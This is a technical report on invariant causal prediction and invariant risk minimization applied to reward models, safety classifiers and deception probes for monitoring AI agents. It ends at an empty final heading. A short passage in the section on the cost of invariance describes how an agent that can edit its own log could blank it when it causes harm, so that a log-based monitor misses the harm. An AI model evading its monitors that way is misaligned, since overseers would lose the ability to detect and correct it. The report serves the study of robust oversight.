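# Invariant causal prediction and the reliability of AI oversight signals under distribution shift

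## What oversight signals are and how a change of distribution breaks them

An oversight signal is a measurement used to judge or correct an AI system, such as a score for the quality of an answer or an alarm for requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Its target, written Y, is what the signal should track, such as whether the answer is good or the request is malicious. When the signal is used, Y is unknown or too expensive to determine. Developers therefore fit the signal on examples where Y has already been determined, then run it on new material where it hasn't. Whether the signal still tracks Y in the same way on the new material is a statistical question. One family of approaches to it starts from invariant causal prediction (ICP), a procedure that looks for relations that hold in the same form across several settings.

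### Reward models, text classifiers and probes

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single number to a response. It learns from pairs of responses that human annotators have compared. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), training fits the scores, r, to the annotators' choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The developer then tunes a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Developers also use reward models to rerank candidate answers, filter data and automate evaluation, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

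Tuning itself causes a distribution shift, because the tuned policy produces responses from a different distribution than the one the annotators judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this mismatch to a shift in a classifier's inputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the mismatch as a separate source of error in its theory.

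Text classifiers take text written by a person or a model and return a category, such as safe or unsafe, or a probability. Widely used ones such as Llama Guard 3 are trained for content moderation on user inputs and model outputs. *UniGuard* (2026) discusses them alongside AgentDoG, a separate classifier for the logs of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The training text need not come from real users. *Fence* (2026) trains a classifier to detect prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions) on synthetic examples seeded with 500 harmless queries from internal logs, and tests it on real queries annotated by people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and checks for needless refusals on 5,000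 real conversations.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token, or word fragment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind builds probes to detect cyberattack requests. DeepMind runs labeled prompts through the model, collects each token's vector at one middle layer, and fits weights that separate the attacks from the rest. In the simplest version, the score is the average of w·x over all tokens, where x is a token's vector and w the fitted weights. A score above a threshold can trigger a countermeasure. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. DeepMind now runs such probes on user traffic to Gemini. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a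 probe screens the traffic and passes part of it on to a text classifier.

### From role-play to work logs

A developer who wants to detect deception needs examples of it. Models rarely deceive on their own, so examples are scarce, but role-play is an easy way to get them. A prompt casts the model as a character with a reason to lie, and a grader marks each answer as honest or deceptive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on such data. They averaged each response's activations over its tokens, dropped responses the grader found ambiguous, and fitted a logistic regression.

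The developer now uses this probe to monitor an agent at work. The agent's log may have a great many steps, each with some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) monitor agents in roughly this way in *Telling FIBS*, though they train on far more varied data than role-play alone. After every tool call, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn, and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

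X denotes the features from which the signal predicts the target Y; here they are the activations. The data distribution, P(X, Y), describes how often each combination of features and target occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the data used to fit the signal and the data on which the signal is later used. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) classify these shifts by cause. The move from role-play to work logs can involve several of these types at once.

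One kind of shift is a change in the inputs. In its pure form, P(X) differs while P(Y | X), the probability of the target given the features, stays the same: any particular transcript would get the same label in either place, but different transcripts turn up. Work logs are longer than role-play exchanges and full of code and error messages. The training set of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which they call largely artificial, contains the model's reasoning in only 5.5 percent of its rows, whereas agents reason at every step. Such a shift can make a probe unreliable even though P(Y | X) is unchanged, because training determines the probe's output only where there were training data. A probe that averages over tokens can also fail because of length alone. A lie of 20 tokens makes up a fifth of the average in a 100-token reply and a thousandth of it in a 20,000-token log. Kramár and colleagues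 designed probes that take a maximum over tokens partly for this reason, and they deliberately left long inputs out of training because of the expense.

In a base-rate shift, the target Y becomes more or less common, while P(X | Y), the distribution of the inputs given the target, stays the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on a set in which exactly half the examples were falsehoods, a proportion unlikely in real use. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, had so few real cases of concealment and equivocation that training the probes required synthetic ones generated by a language model.

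Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive steps and 1 percent of honest ones. On balanced data, about 99 of every 100 flags are correct. If only one step in a thousand is deceptive, a million steps contain 1,000 deceptive ones. The detector flags 900 of these, along with 9,990 honest steps, so about 8 in 100 flags are correct, even though the detector hasn't changed. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, doesn't depend on how common positives are, so the detector still ranks steps as well as before. Someone who knows the new base rate can correct the detector's odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old.

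The relation between the features and the target can change. In role-play, lies come with a persona and often with an instruction to deceive, so a probe that responds to the persona can do well on such data. In a work log there may be no persona, and *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) points to deception that emerges during a task without explicit instructions or external incentives. The same probe would then miss the agent's lies, and it might flag a villain's dialogue that a user requested. Moving the threshold or correcting for the base rate cannot help, because the probe's score no longer carries information about whether the agent is lying. This is the most damaging of the changes, and good performance on held-out role-play data does not rule it out.

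### Environments, causes and spurious features

An environment is a setting in which data come from one fixed distribution, such as one dataset, one prompt format, or one version of the monitored model. The standard example of why environments matter comes from recognizing animals in photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial image recognition service correctly labeled a cow in an alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the pictures and picks the predictor with the lowest average error. A predictor that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels has a low average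 error on these pictures, but it mislabels a cow on sand.

The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the target in the training data through a relation that can change elsewhere. Suppose that pasture appears behind 80 percent of the cows in pictures from one country and 90 percent in pictures from another. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cow and pasture varies, while the shape of the animal goes with the label "cow" in both. Shuffling the pictures into one pooled dataset removes that evidence.

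To say why some relations vary and others do not, statisticians use a structural equation model. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and random noise. The variables on the right-hand side are the parents, or direct causes, of the one on the left. An intervention replaces one of the equations, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the others in place. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three lines, where v is a variance that differs between environments:

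X₁ ← noise with variance v
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance v
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Here X₁ is the parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for every v. With both variables, the best weights are 1/(v + 1) on X₁ and v/(v + 1) on X₂, which are 1/11 and 10/11 for v = 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 for v = 20. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts most of its weight on X₂, which is a nearly clean copy of Y, and this works well within these environments. If an intervention then sets X₂ to a million, the pooled predictor is off by almost a million, while the predictor built on X₁ is as accurate as before.

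Y causes X₂, but X₂ still counts as spurious in the sense used here because an intervention can break the link between them. A monitor that relies on the phrases an agent uses to cover up a failure could break in a similar way, because training that changes the agent's style would change the phrases but leave the deception.

A predictor based on a real cause can also fail when that cause is only one of several. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which introduced ICP, that prediction from an incomplete set of direct causes need not be invariant. For example, an instruction to lie causes lying in role-play, but when an agent reports success after failing a test, the lie has some other cause, which a detector built around the instruction cannot detect.

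### The claim and where it comes from

This report tests the claim that a signal survives a shift if its relation to the target is invariant across a set of environments that includes deployment. Invariance here means that P(Y | signal = s, environment = e) is the same for every e in the set, so a reading of 0.8 goes with deception equally often in all of them. The phrase "relation to the target" needs some care, because a base-rate shift changes P(Y | signal) but leaves P(signal | Y) the same. Which of these two conditional distributions is likely to be stable depends on whether the features are causes or effects of the target.

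An invariant signal is also not necessarily useful. A signal that gives every input the same value can be perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point about regression on an empty set of features.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring that the environments include deployment. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) separates the environments we have data from and a much larger set that also contains future environments. Invariance can be tested only in the environments with data. To extend it to the larger set, Bühlmann assumes that a change of environment does not act directly on the target or alter the mechanism that links it to the features. A new topic or prompt format plausibly meets those conditions, but retraining that gives a model new reasons or new ways to deceive plausibly does not.

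The idea predates machine learning. In the 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called an economic equation autonomous to the degree that it keeps holding when other parts of the economy change. He used the example of a car, where tests on a flat, dry road give an accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the top speed. That relation fails as soon as any working part changes, but the laws of friction still apply. In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues brought a related idea to machine learning as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which applies the principle to the reasoning of language models, states that the distribution of an effect given its direct causes stays the same when the distribution of the causes changes.

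Haavelmo inferred invariance from causes. In 2015, Peters and colleagues did the reverse, using invariance across environments to look for causes. In 2019, invariant risk minimization (IRM) extended the approach to images, where no one can give the method a list of meaningful variables and a causal graph over single pixels makes little sense. Text and activations have the same problem, which is one reason results from economics or genetics do not apply directly to oversight.

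Applications to oversight are recent and partial. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found a small but growing body of work that adapts invariant learning and causal representation learning to language models and reinforcement learning. They found that research on deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training to avoid correction, still consisted mostly of conceptual analysis, evaluation and early attempts at mitigation.

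## Theorems on finding invariant predictors from several environments

Suppose a company monitors a software agent for harm to its live systems. X₁ measures how much the agent changes on a system, Y is the resulting harm, and X₂ counts the errors in the agent's log. Each quantity is expressed as a deviation from its average, so it can be negative. Changes cause harm and harm causes errors, so the example follows the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues. Measuring Y requires a slow investigation, which the company has carried out in a few environments. It wants a rule that predicts Y from X₁, X₂ or both in environments it has not investigated. ICP approaches this problem by running hypothesis tests on sets of named features, and IRM by training a representation.

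### Testing every set of features

ICP rests on one assumption. Peters and colleagues suppose that some set of features, S*, predicts the target through the same equation in every environment:

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

Here μ is a constant, γ is a vector of coefficients that are zero for all features outside S*, and ε is noise. The noise must be independent of the features in S* and have the same distribution in every environment. The features can have any distribution, which can differ between environments. In a linear structural equation model, the direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no environment intervenes on Y itself. In the monitor's case, an environment can alter how much agents change or how the logging works, but not how much harm a given change does.

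S* is unknown, so ICP tests every candidate set of features, including the empty set. For each set S, the null hypothesis is that a single coefficient vector using only the features in S leaves noise that is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment.

Peters and colleagues give two ways to test this. The first fits a least-squares regression to all environments except one, predicts the targets in the environment left out, and uses the Chow test to check whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest. This does not account for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it extends easily to logistic regression, a common form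 of probe. ICP then outputs the features that belong to every set the test did not reject.

In the monitor example, two environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other. The noise terms in Y and X₂ each have variance 1 in both environments. With unlimited data, the four candidate sets give the following results.

| Features in the set | Variance of X₁ is 1 | Variance of X₁ is 4 | Test result |
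|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | rejected |
| X₂ | weight 2/3 | weight 5/6 | rejected |
| X₁ | weight 1, residual variance 1 | the same | accepted |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | the same | accepted |

The two accepted sets have only X₁ in common, so ICP outputs X₁. The set with both features passes because neither environment changed the logging. Someone who chose the accepted set with the smallest error would rely on the log, and would learn of the mistake only when the logging changed. In a third environment with noisier logging, for example with variance 9 for the noise in X₂, the weights would become 9/10 and 1/10, and the test would reject the pair.

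Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, if the environments are varied enough, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The environments are varied enough if changes in the causes make every set that omits a direct cause fail the invariance test, and changes in the effects do the same for every set that includes an effect. The two environments in the table meet the requirement on causes but not the one on effects. Even when both are met, there are usually many invariant sets, because adding a harmless feature such as the hour of the day to an invariant set leaves it invariant. The smallest invariant set contains only the direct causes.

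### The guarantee and the test behind it

Let Ŝ be the set that ICP outputs, and let α be the largest probability with which the test rejects a true null hypothesis. The theorem of Peters and colleagues is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.05, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the output contains any feature from outside S*. ICP tests S* along with the other candidate sets and outputs the intersection of the sets it accepts. If it accepts S*, the output contains only features in S*, and it wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no correction for their number because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*. Accepting a wrong set can remove features from the intersection but cannot add any. When ICP also computes confidence intervals for the coefficients, they cover γ with probability at least 1 − 2α by the same argument.

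The proof does not depend on which variables an environment altered. The test uses only the labels that sort the data into groups, and S* passes whichever variables were intervened on, provided Y was not one of them. So the company can use the test if it knows that the agent's software changed in April but not what the update changed. The grouping can also be crude. Merging two environments makes causes harder to detect but preserves the guarantee, and a single dataset can be split by any variable that Y does not influence, such as the date. The company could not split cases by whether a customer complained, which is downstream of Y, because the group with complaints would show more harm for the same amount of change, and even the true cause would fail the test.

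Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee on simulated data from 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5 percent. Every other method they tested reached 40 percent or more in some settings.

But the guarantee depends on a valid test, which is hard to obtain. Patel measured how often different tests rejected the true set of causes at a nominal level of 5 percent. One natural design rejected it about half the time in linear models, and another rejected it every time. The design that Patel adopted had an error rate between 6 and 9 percent, depending on the model. Strong interventions push the environments into different regions of feature space, so a test that controls imperfectly for the features rejects the true set because of this separation, even though the relation to Y has not changed. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 1,000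 samples, the intersection still included 0.38 false features per run on average, because the test sometimes rejected the true set.

Oversight data are likely to have the same problem, because activations from role-play and work logs probably lie far apart, and Patel's tests were least reliable under that condition. Anyone who ran ICP on probe features would first need to check the test on data with a known answer.

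### Empty and incomplete answers

If all environments are identical, ICP outputs the empty set. Y then has the same distribution everywhere, so the hypothesis for the empty set is true and the test normally accepts it. ICP outputs the intersection of all accepted sets, which is then empty. The same happens when environments differ only in ways that do not affect Y or the features related to it. ICP would therefore return the empty set for a role-play dataset split at random into five parts, however large the dataset.

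With unlimited data, adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes that ICP identifies, and may enlarge it. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes in linear models with Gaussian noise if, for example, each variable other than Y is fixed in a separate experiment at a value other than its average. One environment that disturbs the noise in all the features at once also suffices. In some causal graphs, an experiment on a single well-placed cause is enough. However, not every experiment helps. Peters and colleagues construct a model in which two causes offset each other, and fixing either one at its average leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so ICP again outputs nothing.

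ICP can also return an empty answer when an environment acts on Y directly, for instance after an update that makes the same changes do more damage. Bühlmann explains that the test then rejects every set given enough data, unless effects cancel exactly. The test also usually rejects every set when it assumes a linear relation and the true one is strongly nonlinear. This failure is safe because ICP returns no false causes, but users should check the individual tests to find out why the answer is empty. If the empty set passed, the environments were too alike. If every set failed, either the mechanism behind Y changed or the statistical model was wrong, and collecting more environments of the same kind won't help.

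In the best-known application of ICP, Peters and colleagues studied 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of normal yeast as one environment and strains that each lacked one gene as the other. According to Bühlmann, ICP found only eight significant cause–effect pairs, and held-out deletion experiments confirmed six of them. A random guess would have been right about 9 percent of the time. ICP was usually right but found few pairs, so it solves only part of the problem for a monitor, which needs a usable prediction in every case.

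The search also requires a lot of computation. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first cut the candidates to ten genes per target and considered sets of at most three. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that merely deciding whether two environments share any nonzero invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, even with perfect knowledge of the correlations. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Other researchers look for better ways to search. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), for example, uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization that handles yes-or-no choices about features.

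### Training a representation instead

IRM does not need a list of meaningful features, which text and activations do not provide. It trains a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into a vector, together with a classifier w that turns the vector into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as follows, where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
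subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

The problem has two levels because checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment, which is itself an optimization problem. Φ satisfies the constraint when one classifier is best in every environment. For squared error, this means that the average of Y given a value of Φ is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

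The IRM constraint is weaker than ICP's requirement, which covers the whole distribution of the noise and not only its average. In the model of Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance v, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ gives a weight of 1 in both environments, so X₁ satisfies the IRM constraint. But the residuals also have variance v, which differs between environments, so ICP rejects X₁. It rejects every other set too and outputs nothing. If harm is just less predictable on some systems than on others, IRM can still use the cause of harm as a predictor, but ICP cannot.

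Because the two-level problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it in practice with IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The first term is the training error, as in ERM, and the second is the invariance penalty. If multiplying all predictions by 1.01 or by 0.99 would lower the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

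A single multiplier can detect differences between whole classifiers because any invertible transformation can move from the classifier into the representation without changing the predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors and convex errors, some representation has a common best classifier exactly when the error has zero slope with respect to the multiplier in every environment. They rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between the best classifiers for each environment, because it is discontinuous at the solution that training should find.

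In the monitor example, ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. With these weights, the slope is about +0.59 at v = 10, where smaller predictions would reduce the error, and about −0.59 at v = 20, where larger ones would. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ERM settles on these weights. The penalty squares each slope before adding them, so they don't cancel, and it comes to 0.69.

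Only two linear rules have zero penalty, one that predicts X₁ and one that always predicts zero. The X₁ rule has the lower objective of the two because its total error across the two environments is 30, compared with 60 for the zero rule. But the pooled rule has a total error of only 1.9, so λ must exceed about 41 before the X₁ rule has a lower objective than the pooled rule. Training accuracy cannot be used to choose λ because it is always highest at λ = 0.

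### How many environments IRM needs

IRM enforces invariance in the training environments, but the monitor depends on invariance in other environments too. Arjovsky and colleagues define the full set of environments through valid interventions. An intervention is valid if it creates no causal cycle, leaves the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given those causes within a finite range. Everything else can change without limit. They state that, over this full set, the invariant predictor is the one that uses only the direct causes of Y, and that it also has the lowest worst-case error.

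A new log format and an agent that suddenly makes a hundred times as many changes are both valid interventions, but an update after which the same changes do more damage is not. Unreliable labels can also break the validity condition. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats different wordings of the same request as environments and points out that reward signals are more reliable in some contexts than in others. Purely random labeling errors that leave the average label correct would not harm IRM. But if graders are systematically too lenient in one context, the average label given the true causes differs there, and the theory no longer applies.

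For linear models, Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. It assumes that Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is a group of hidden variables and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second group of hidden variables, Z₂, can be related to Z₁ and ε in any way, and the relationship can differ between environments. The observed d-dimensional input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which Z₁ can be recovered. These assumptions suit activations better than ICP's do, because the individual coordinates of X don't have to be meaningful.

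Let Φ be a matrix of rank r, so that it keeps r independent directions of the input. The theorem requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments in what Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position. Then Φ yields an invariant predictor in the training environments if and only if it yields one in all environments.

The proof is by contradiction. If a wrong predictor passed in every training environment, each environment would give a vector that Φ must map to zero. By general position, these vectors would span more than d − r dimensions, but a matrix of rank r can map only d − r dimensions to zero.

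The formula requires one environment for each direction that Φ discards, plus d/r more, which is small if Φ keeps most directions and very large if it keeps only a few. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, a representation that discards 100 directions needs at least 102 environments, while one that keeps a single direction, as a linear probe does, needs 8,192. Few developers have labeled examples of deception from that many distinct sources.

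Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. It requires at least four environments for the two-feature monitor, but two were enough to single out X₁ in the calculation above. Two were also often enough in the experiments Arjovsky and colleagues ran, including one on colored images of digits. They also simulated data from three environments, with 20 features, hidden common causes and scrambled inputs. IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all the setups, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

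General position is a mild condition in theory, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that almost any choice of covariances satisfies it. It is more demanding with finite data. For example, a hundred paraphrases of one role-play prompt could satisfy it mathematically but differ too little to measure.

The theorem also covers only linear representations, so its guarantee does not extend to a reward model or text classifier trained with IRMv1. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of the theorem and could not. Later work found cases in which the method fails.

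### Why training for the worst case only interpolates

Robust optimization is a simpler response to varied environments. It minimizes the largest error among them, possibly after subtracting a baseline from each so that noisy environments don't dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors, with no negative weights. For a linear rule with squared error, robust optimization is the same as ordinary training on a different mix of the same data.

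For the monitor, any such mix has an average v between 10 and 20, so the best weight on the log, v/(v + 1), lies between 10/11 and 20/21. Errors are largest where v = 20, so minimizing the larger error without baselines gives a weight of 20/21. This rule is intended to be robust, but it relies on the log slightly more than the pooled rule does.

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) describes mixtures of training environments as a common model of interpolation. Worst-case training limits the damage if next month's cases are a new mixture of the systems already investigated, but it offers no protection outside such mixtures. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes the goal of robustness to new distributions from robust optimization, which is one method and often does not achieve that goal.

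IRM can extrapolate because it uses differences between environments as evidence about which relation is stable. Comparing two values of v is enough to show that the weight on X₂ changes while the weight on X₁ doesn't. The rule based on X₁ remains the best prediction from the cause at any v. At v = 0.1, even with an intact log, the two-feature rule fitted at v = 10 has a mean squared error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone.

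*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) goes beyond mixtures in another way, by letting some of the weights become negative. A simpler variant penalizes differences between the environments' errors. In the monitor's case, this penalty would wrongly favor the pooled rule, with errors of 0.92 and 0.96, over the rule based on X₁, with errors of 10 and 20. A signal can have equal errors across environments without having the same relation to the target in each, and vice versa.

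### What invariance costs the monitor

Suppose the company has fitted the two-feature rule and the invariant rule on data with v = 10. The table gives each rule's weights on X₁ and X₂ in brackets, followed by its mean squared error at v = 10 with the log intact and with the log set to a constant. It also includes a compromise rule with equal weights and a rule that always predicts the average.

| Rule | Log intact | Log fixed at 0 | Log fixed at 10 |
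|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (1/11, 10/11) | 0.91 | 18.3 | 100.9 |
| Equal weights (1/2, 1/2) | 2.75 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| X₁ only (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always the average (0, 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

While the log works, the invariant rule has eleven times the error of the two-feature rule because it discards a feature that is almost a copy of the harm. Once the log is stuck at zero, the two-feature rule is hardly better than no monitor, while the invariant rule's error is unchanged. If the log breaks at random and nobody notices, the invariant rule has the lower average error only when the log is broken in more than 11 out of 21 cases, or about 52 percent. The company should therefore keep using the log if it faces only ordinary malfunctions. If it can tell when the log has failed, it can do better than either rule by switching to X₁ at that point.

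An agent that can edit its own log, however, could blank it exactly when it does harm. Suppose X₁ = 11 and the expected harm is 11. With an honest log, the two-feature rule predicts about 11. With a blank log it predicts 1, which is unlikely to set off an alarm, while the invariant rule still predicts 11. Comparing the rules by average error over all cases is then misleading, because the two-feature rule's errors fall where the monitor matters most.

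The choice between the rules also assumes that X₁ is available. If a monitor reads only an agent's transcript or activations, its inputs may all be effects of the target, and removing every effect would leave the empty set.

The same trade-off appears throughout the statistical literature. Gu and colleagues return to the example of cows and camels, with backgrounds that match the animal in 95 percent of pictures in one environment and 70 percent in another. An invariant classifier ignores the background, which is the right choice if the link between background and animal reverses completely, but loses accuracy in any new environment where the background still matches more than half the time. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) also notes that causal predictors often perform worse than alternatives when the shifts are of limited strength.

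Several methods therefore treat invariance as a matter of degree. *Anchor regression* (2018) splits the residuals into a part that the environment explains and a remainder. If the environments are discrete, the explained part is the average residual in each environment. The method minimizes the squared remainder plus γ times the square of the explained part, where γ is now a number the user chooses. At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. The central theorem is that, in a linear model, this sum equals the worst error over all shifts up to a strength set by γ, in the directions in which the training environments already moved the data. A larger γ protects against stronger shifts but raises the error on data that have shifted little or not at all. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the approach to use prior knowledge of the shifts' strength and direction.

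This lets a developer decide how much accuracy to give up for protection against a given size of shift, but only for shifts in directions that appear in the training environments. In the monitor's two environments, all the averages are zero and only the variances differ, so the explained part is zero for every rule and anchor regression gives the same answer as ERM for every γ. To use this method to protect against a blank log, the company would need training data in which the log's average level had changed independently of the harm.

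## Theorems on causal direction, applied to reward models and monitors

The software monitor could fall back on X₁ because the amount an agent changes is a cause of the harm. A probe that reads only activations has no such feature, because the activations are effects of the state it is meant to detect. Predicting a cause from its effects is called anticausal prediction. A reward model instead performs causal prediction, which means predicting an effect from its causes, because a person reads the text and then judges it. The direction of prediction determines which conditional distribution is likely to stay the same in a new environment.

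### Independence of cause and mechanism

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) considers the simplest case, with one cause C, one effect E and no hidden common cause. It calls P(E | C) the mechanism, and assumes that the mechanism and P(C), the distribution of the cause, contain no information about each other. If one changes, there is therefore no reason to expect the other to change. One of the paper's examples is gene splicing, where the basic machinery is plausibly the same across species even though the gene sequences differ.

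The assumption usually fails in the reverse direction, because a change in P(C) or in the mechanism tends to alter both P(E) and P(C | E).

When X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y | X), which is also what a predictor is trained to estimate. A change in the distribution of inputs should leave it intact. When Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y). Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The way people draw a 7 is stable, but P(Y | X) equals P(X | Y)P(Y)/P(X) by Bayes' rule, so it changes whenever sevens become more or less common.

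These arguments rest on plausibility, and Schölkopf and colleagues state that they prove no theorems. They check one consequence against published results. If X causes Y, extra unlabeled inputs should not help estimate P(Y | X), but if Y causes X (the anticausal case), they may. Unlabeled data reduced the error of a regression method on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.016), but usually made little improvement on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). There were few datasets, and sorting them by causal direction took subjective judgment.

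Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, later proved a version of the claim for a narrow case, in which Y is an increasing function of X without noise. In this case, unlabeled data help fill in the function between known points if and only if a formal independence condition fails. Janzing and Schölkopf expect it to fail only in the anticausal direction. For language data, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, reviewed more than 100 published results on learning with unlabeled data and about 30 on adapting to new domains, and found that the overall pattern agreed with the theory.

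This asymmetry matters in practice because developers have far more unlabeled logs than labeled ones. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) explains that in the anticausal case, unlabeled inputs from a new environment can reveal how the distribution has shifted, but in the causal case they give no further information about P(Y | X). Unlabeled work logs could therefore help adapt a deception probe, while unlabeled responses from a new policy would not show how raters judge them.

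### Causal direction in oversight data

Jin and colleagues infer the causal direction from how people collected the data. If someone produced one item in response to another, the earlier item is usually the cause. The same task can have either direction. For example, the intention causes the text if authors state their intention before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read the text and guess the intention.

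By this rule, reward modeling is causal prediction, because the responses exist before a rater compares them. P(label | text) should stay the same for new prompts and new policies if the raters and their instructions don't change. The same applies to a moderation classifier trained on messages that annotators have read and labeled.

A reward model can be unreliable even when P(label | text) is stable, because tuning moves the policy's responses away from the reward model's training examples. Raters would judge the new responses by the same standards, but the training data contains little evidence of how those standards apply to them.

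Tuning also makes the independence assumption less plausible. Jin and colleagues mention a classroom where the person asking a question knows the respondent and adjusts the question to suit them, so asking and answering are no longer independent processes. Similarly, tuning on reward scores fits a policy's text to the raters' tastes.

A rater's label can also misrepresent the quality of the answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) draws a causal graph that separates the true reward from the rater's label and lets a spurious factor, such as length, affect the label directly. Given that graph, a method that looks for causes of the label would be right to keep length. Its predictions could be invariant wherever raters share the taste for long answers, but they would still be wrong about quality, because invariance across environments can't reveal a bias that is the same in all of them.

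The label can also cause the text in classifier training data. For the MNLI dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, annotators received a label and wrote text to match it. The same causal direction holds when a developer asks people or a model to write examples of attacks. If the classifier then screens real messages, and annotators determine the correct labels by reading them, the causal direction differs between training and use. The theory then gives no reason to expect either the distribution of labels given text or the distribution of text given labels to stay the same.

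A monitor for deceptive intent resembles the digit classifier because it infers a cause from its effects. The intent, if the model has one, affects the activations and the words, so P(activations | intent) should be the stable part. But the labels may come from something other than the intent. In the role-play data of Yoo and Skapars, a grader read each finished answer and marked it as honest or deceptive. That label is an effect of the text, which is an effect of the activations, so the probe's prediction is causal for the grader's label but anticausal for the intent. If the grader's mistakes depend on wording, the probe can learn the wording and still score well on the grader's labels.

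Statistical analysis of a single dataset often cannot determine the causal direction. *When few labeled target data suffice* shows that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, causal and anticausal accounts fit data from one environment equally well. Developers therefore need to know how the data were generated.

### What ICP discards and what to require instead

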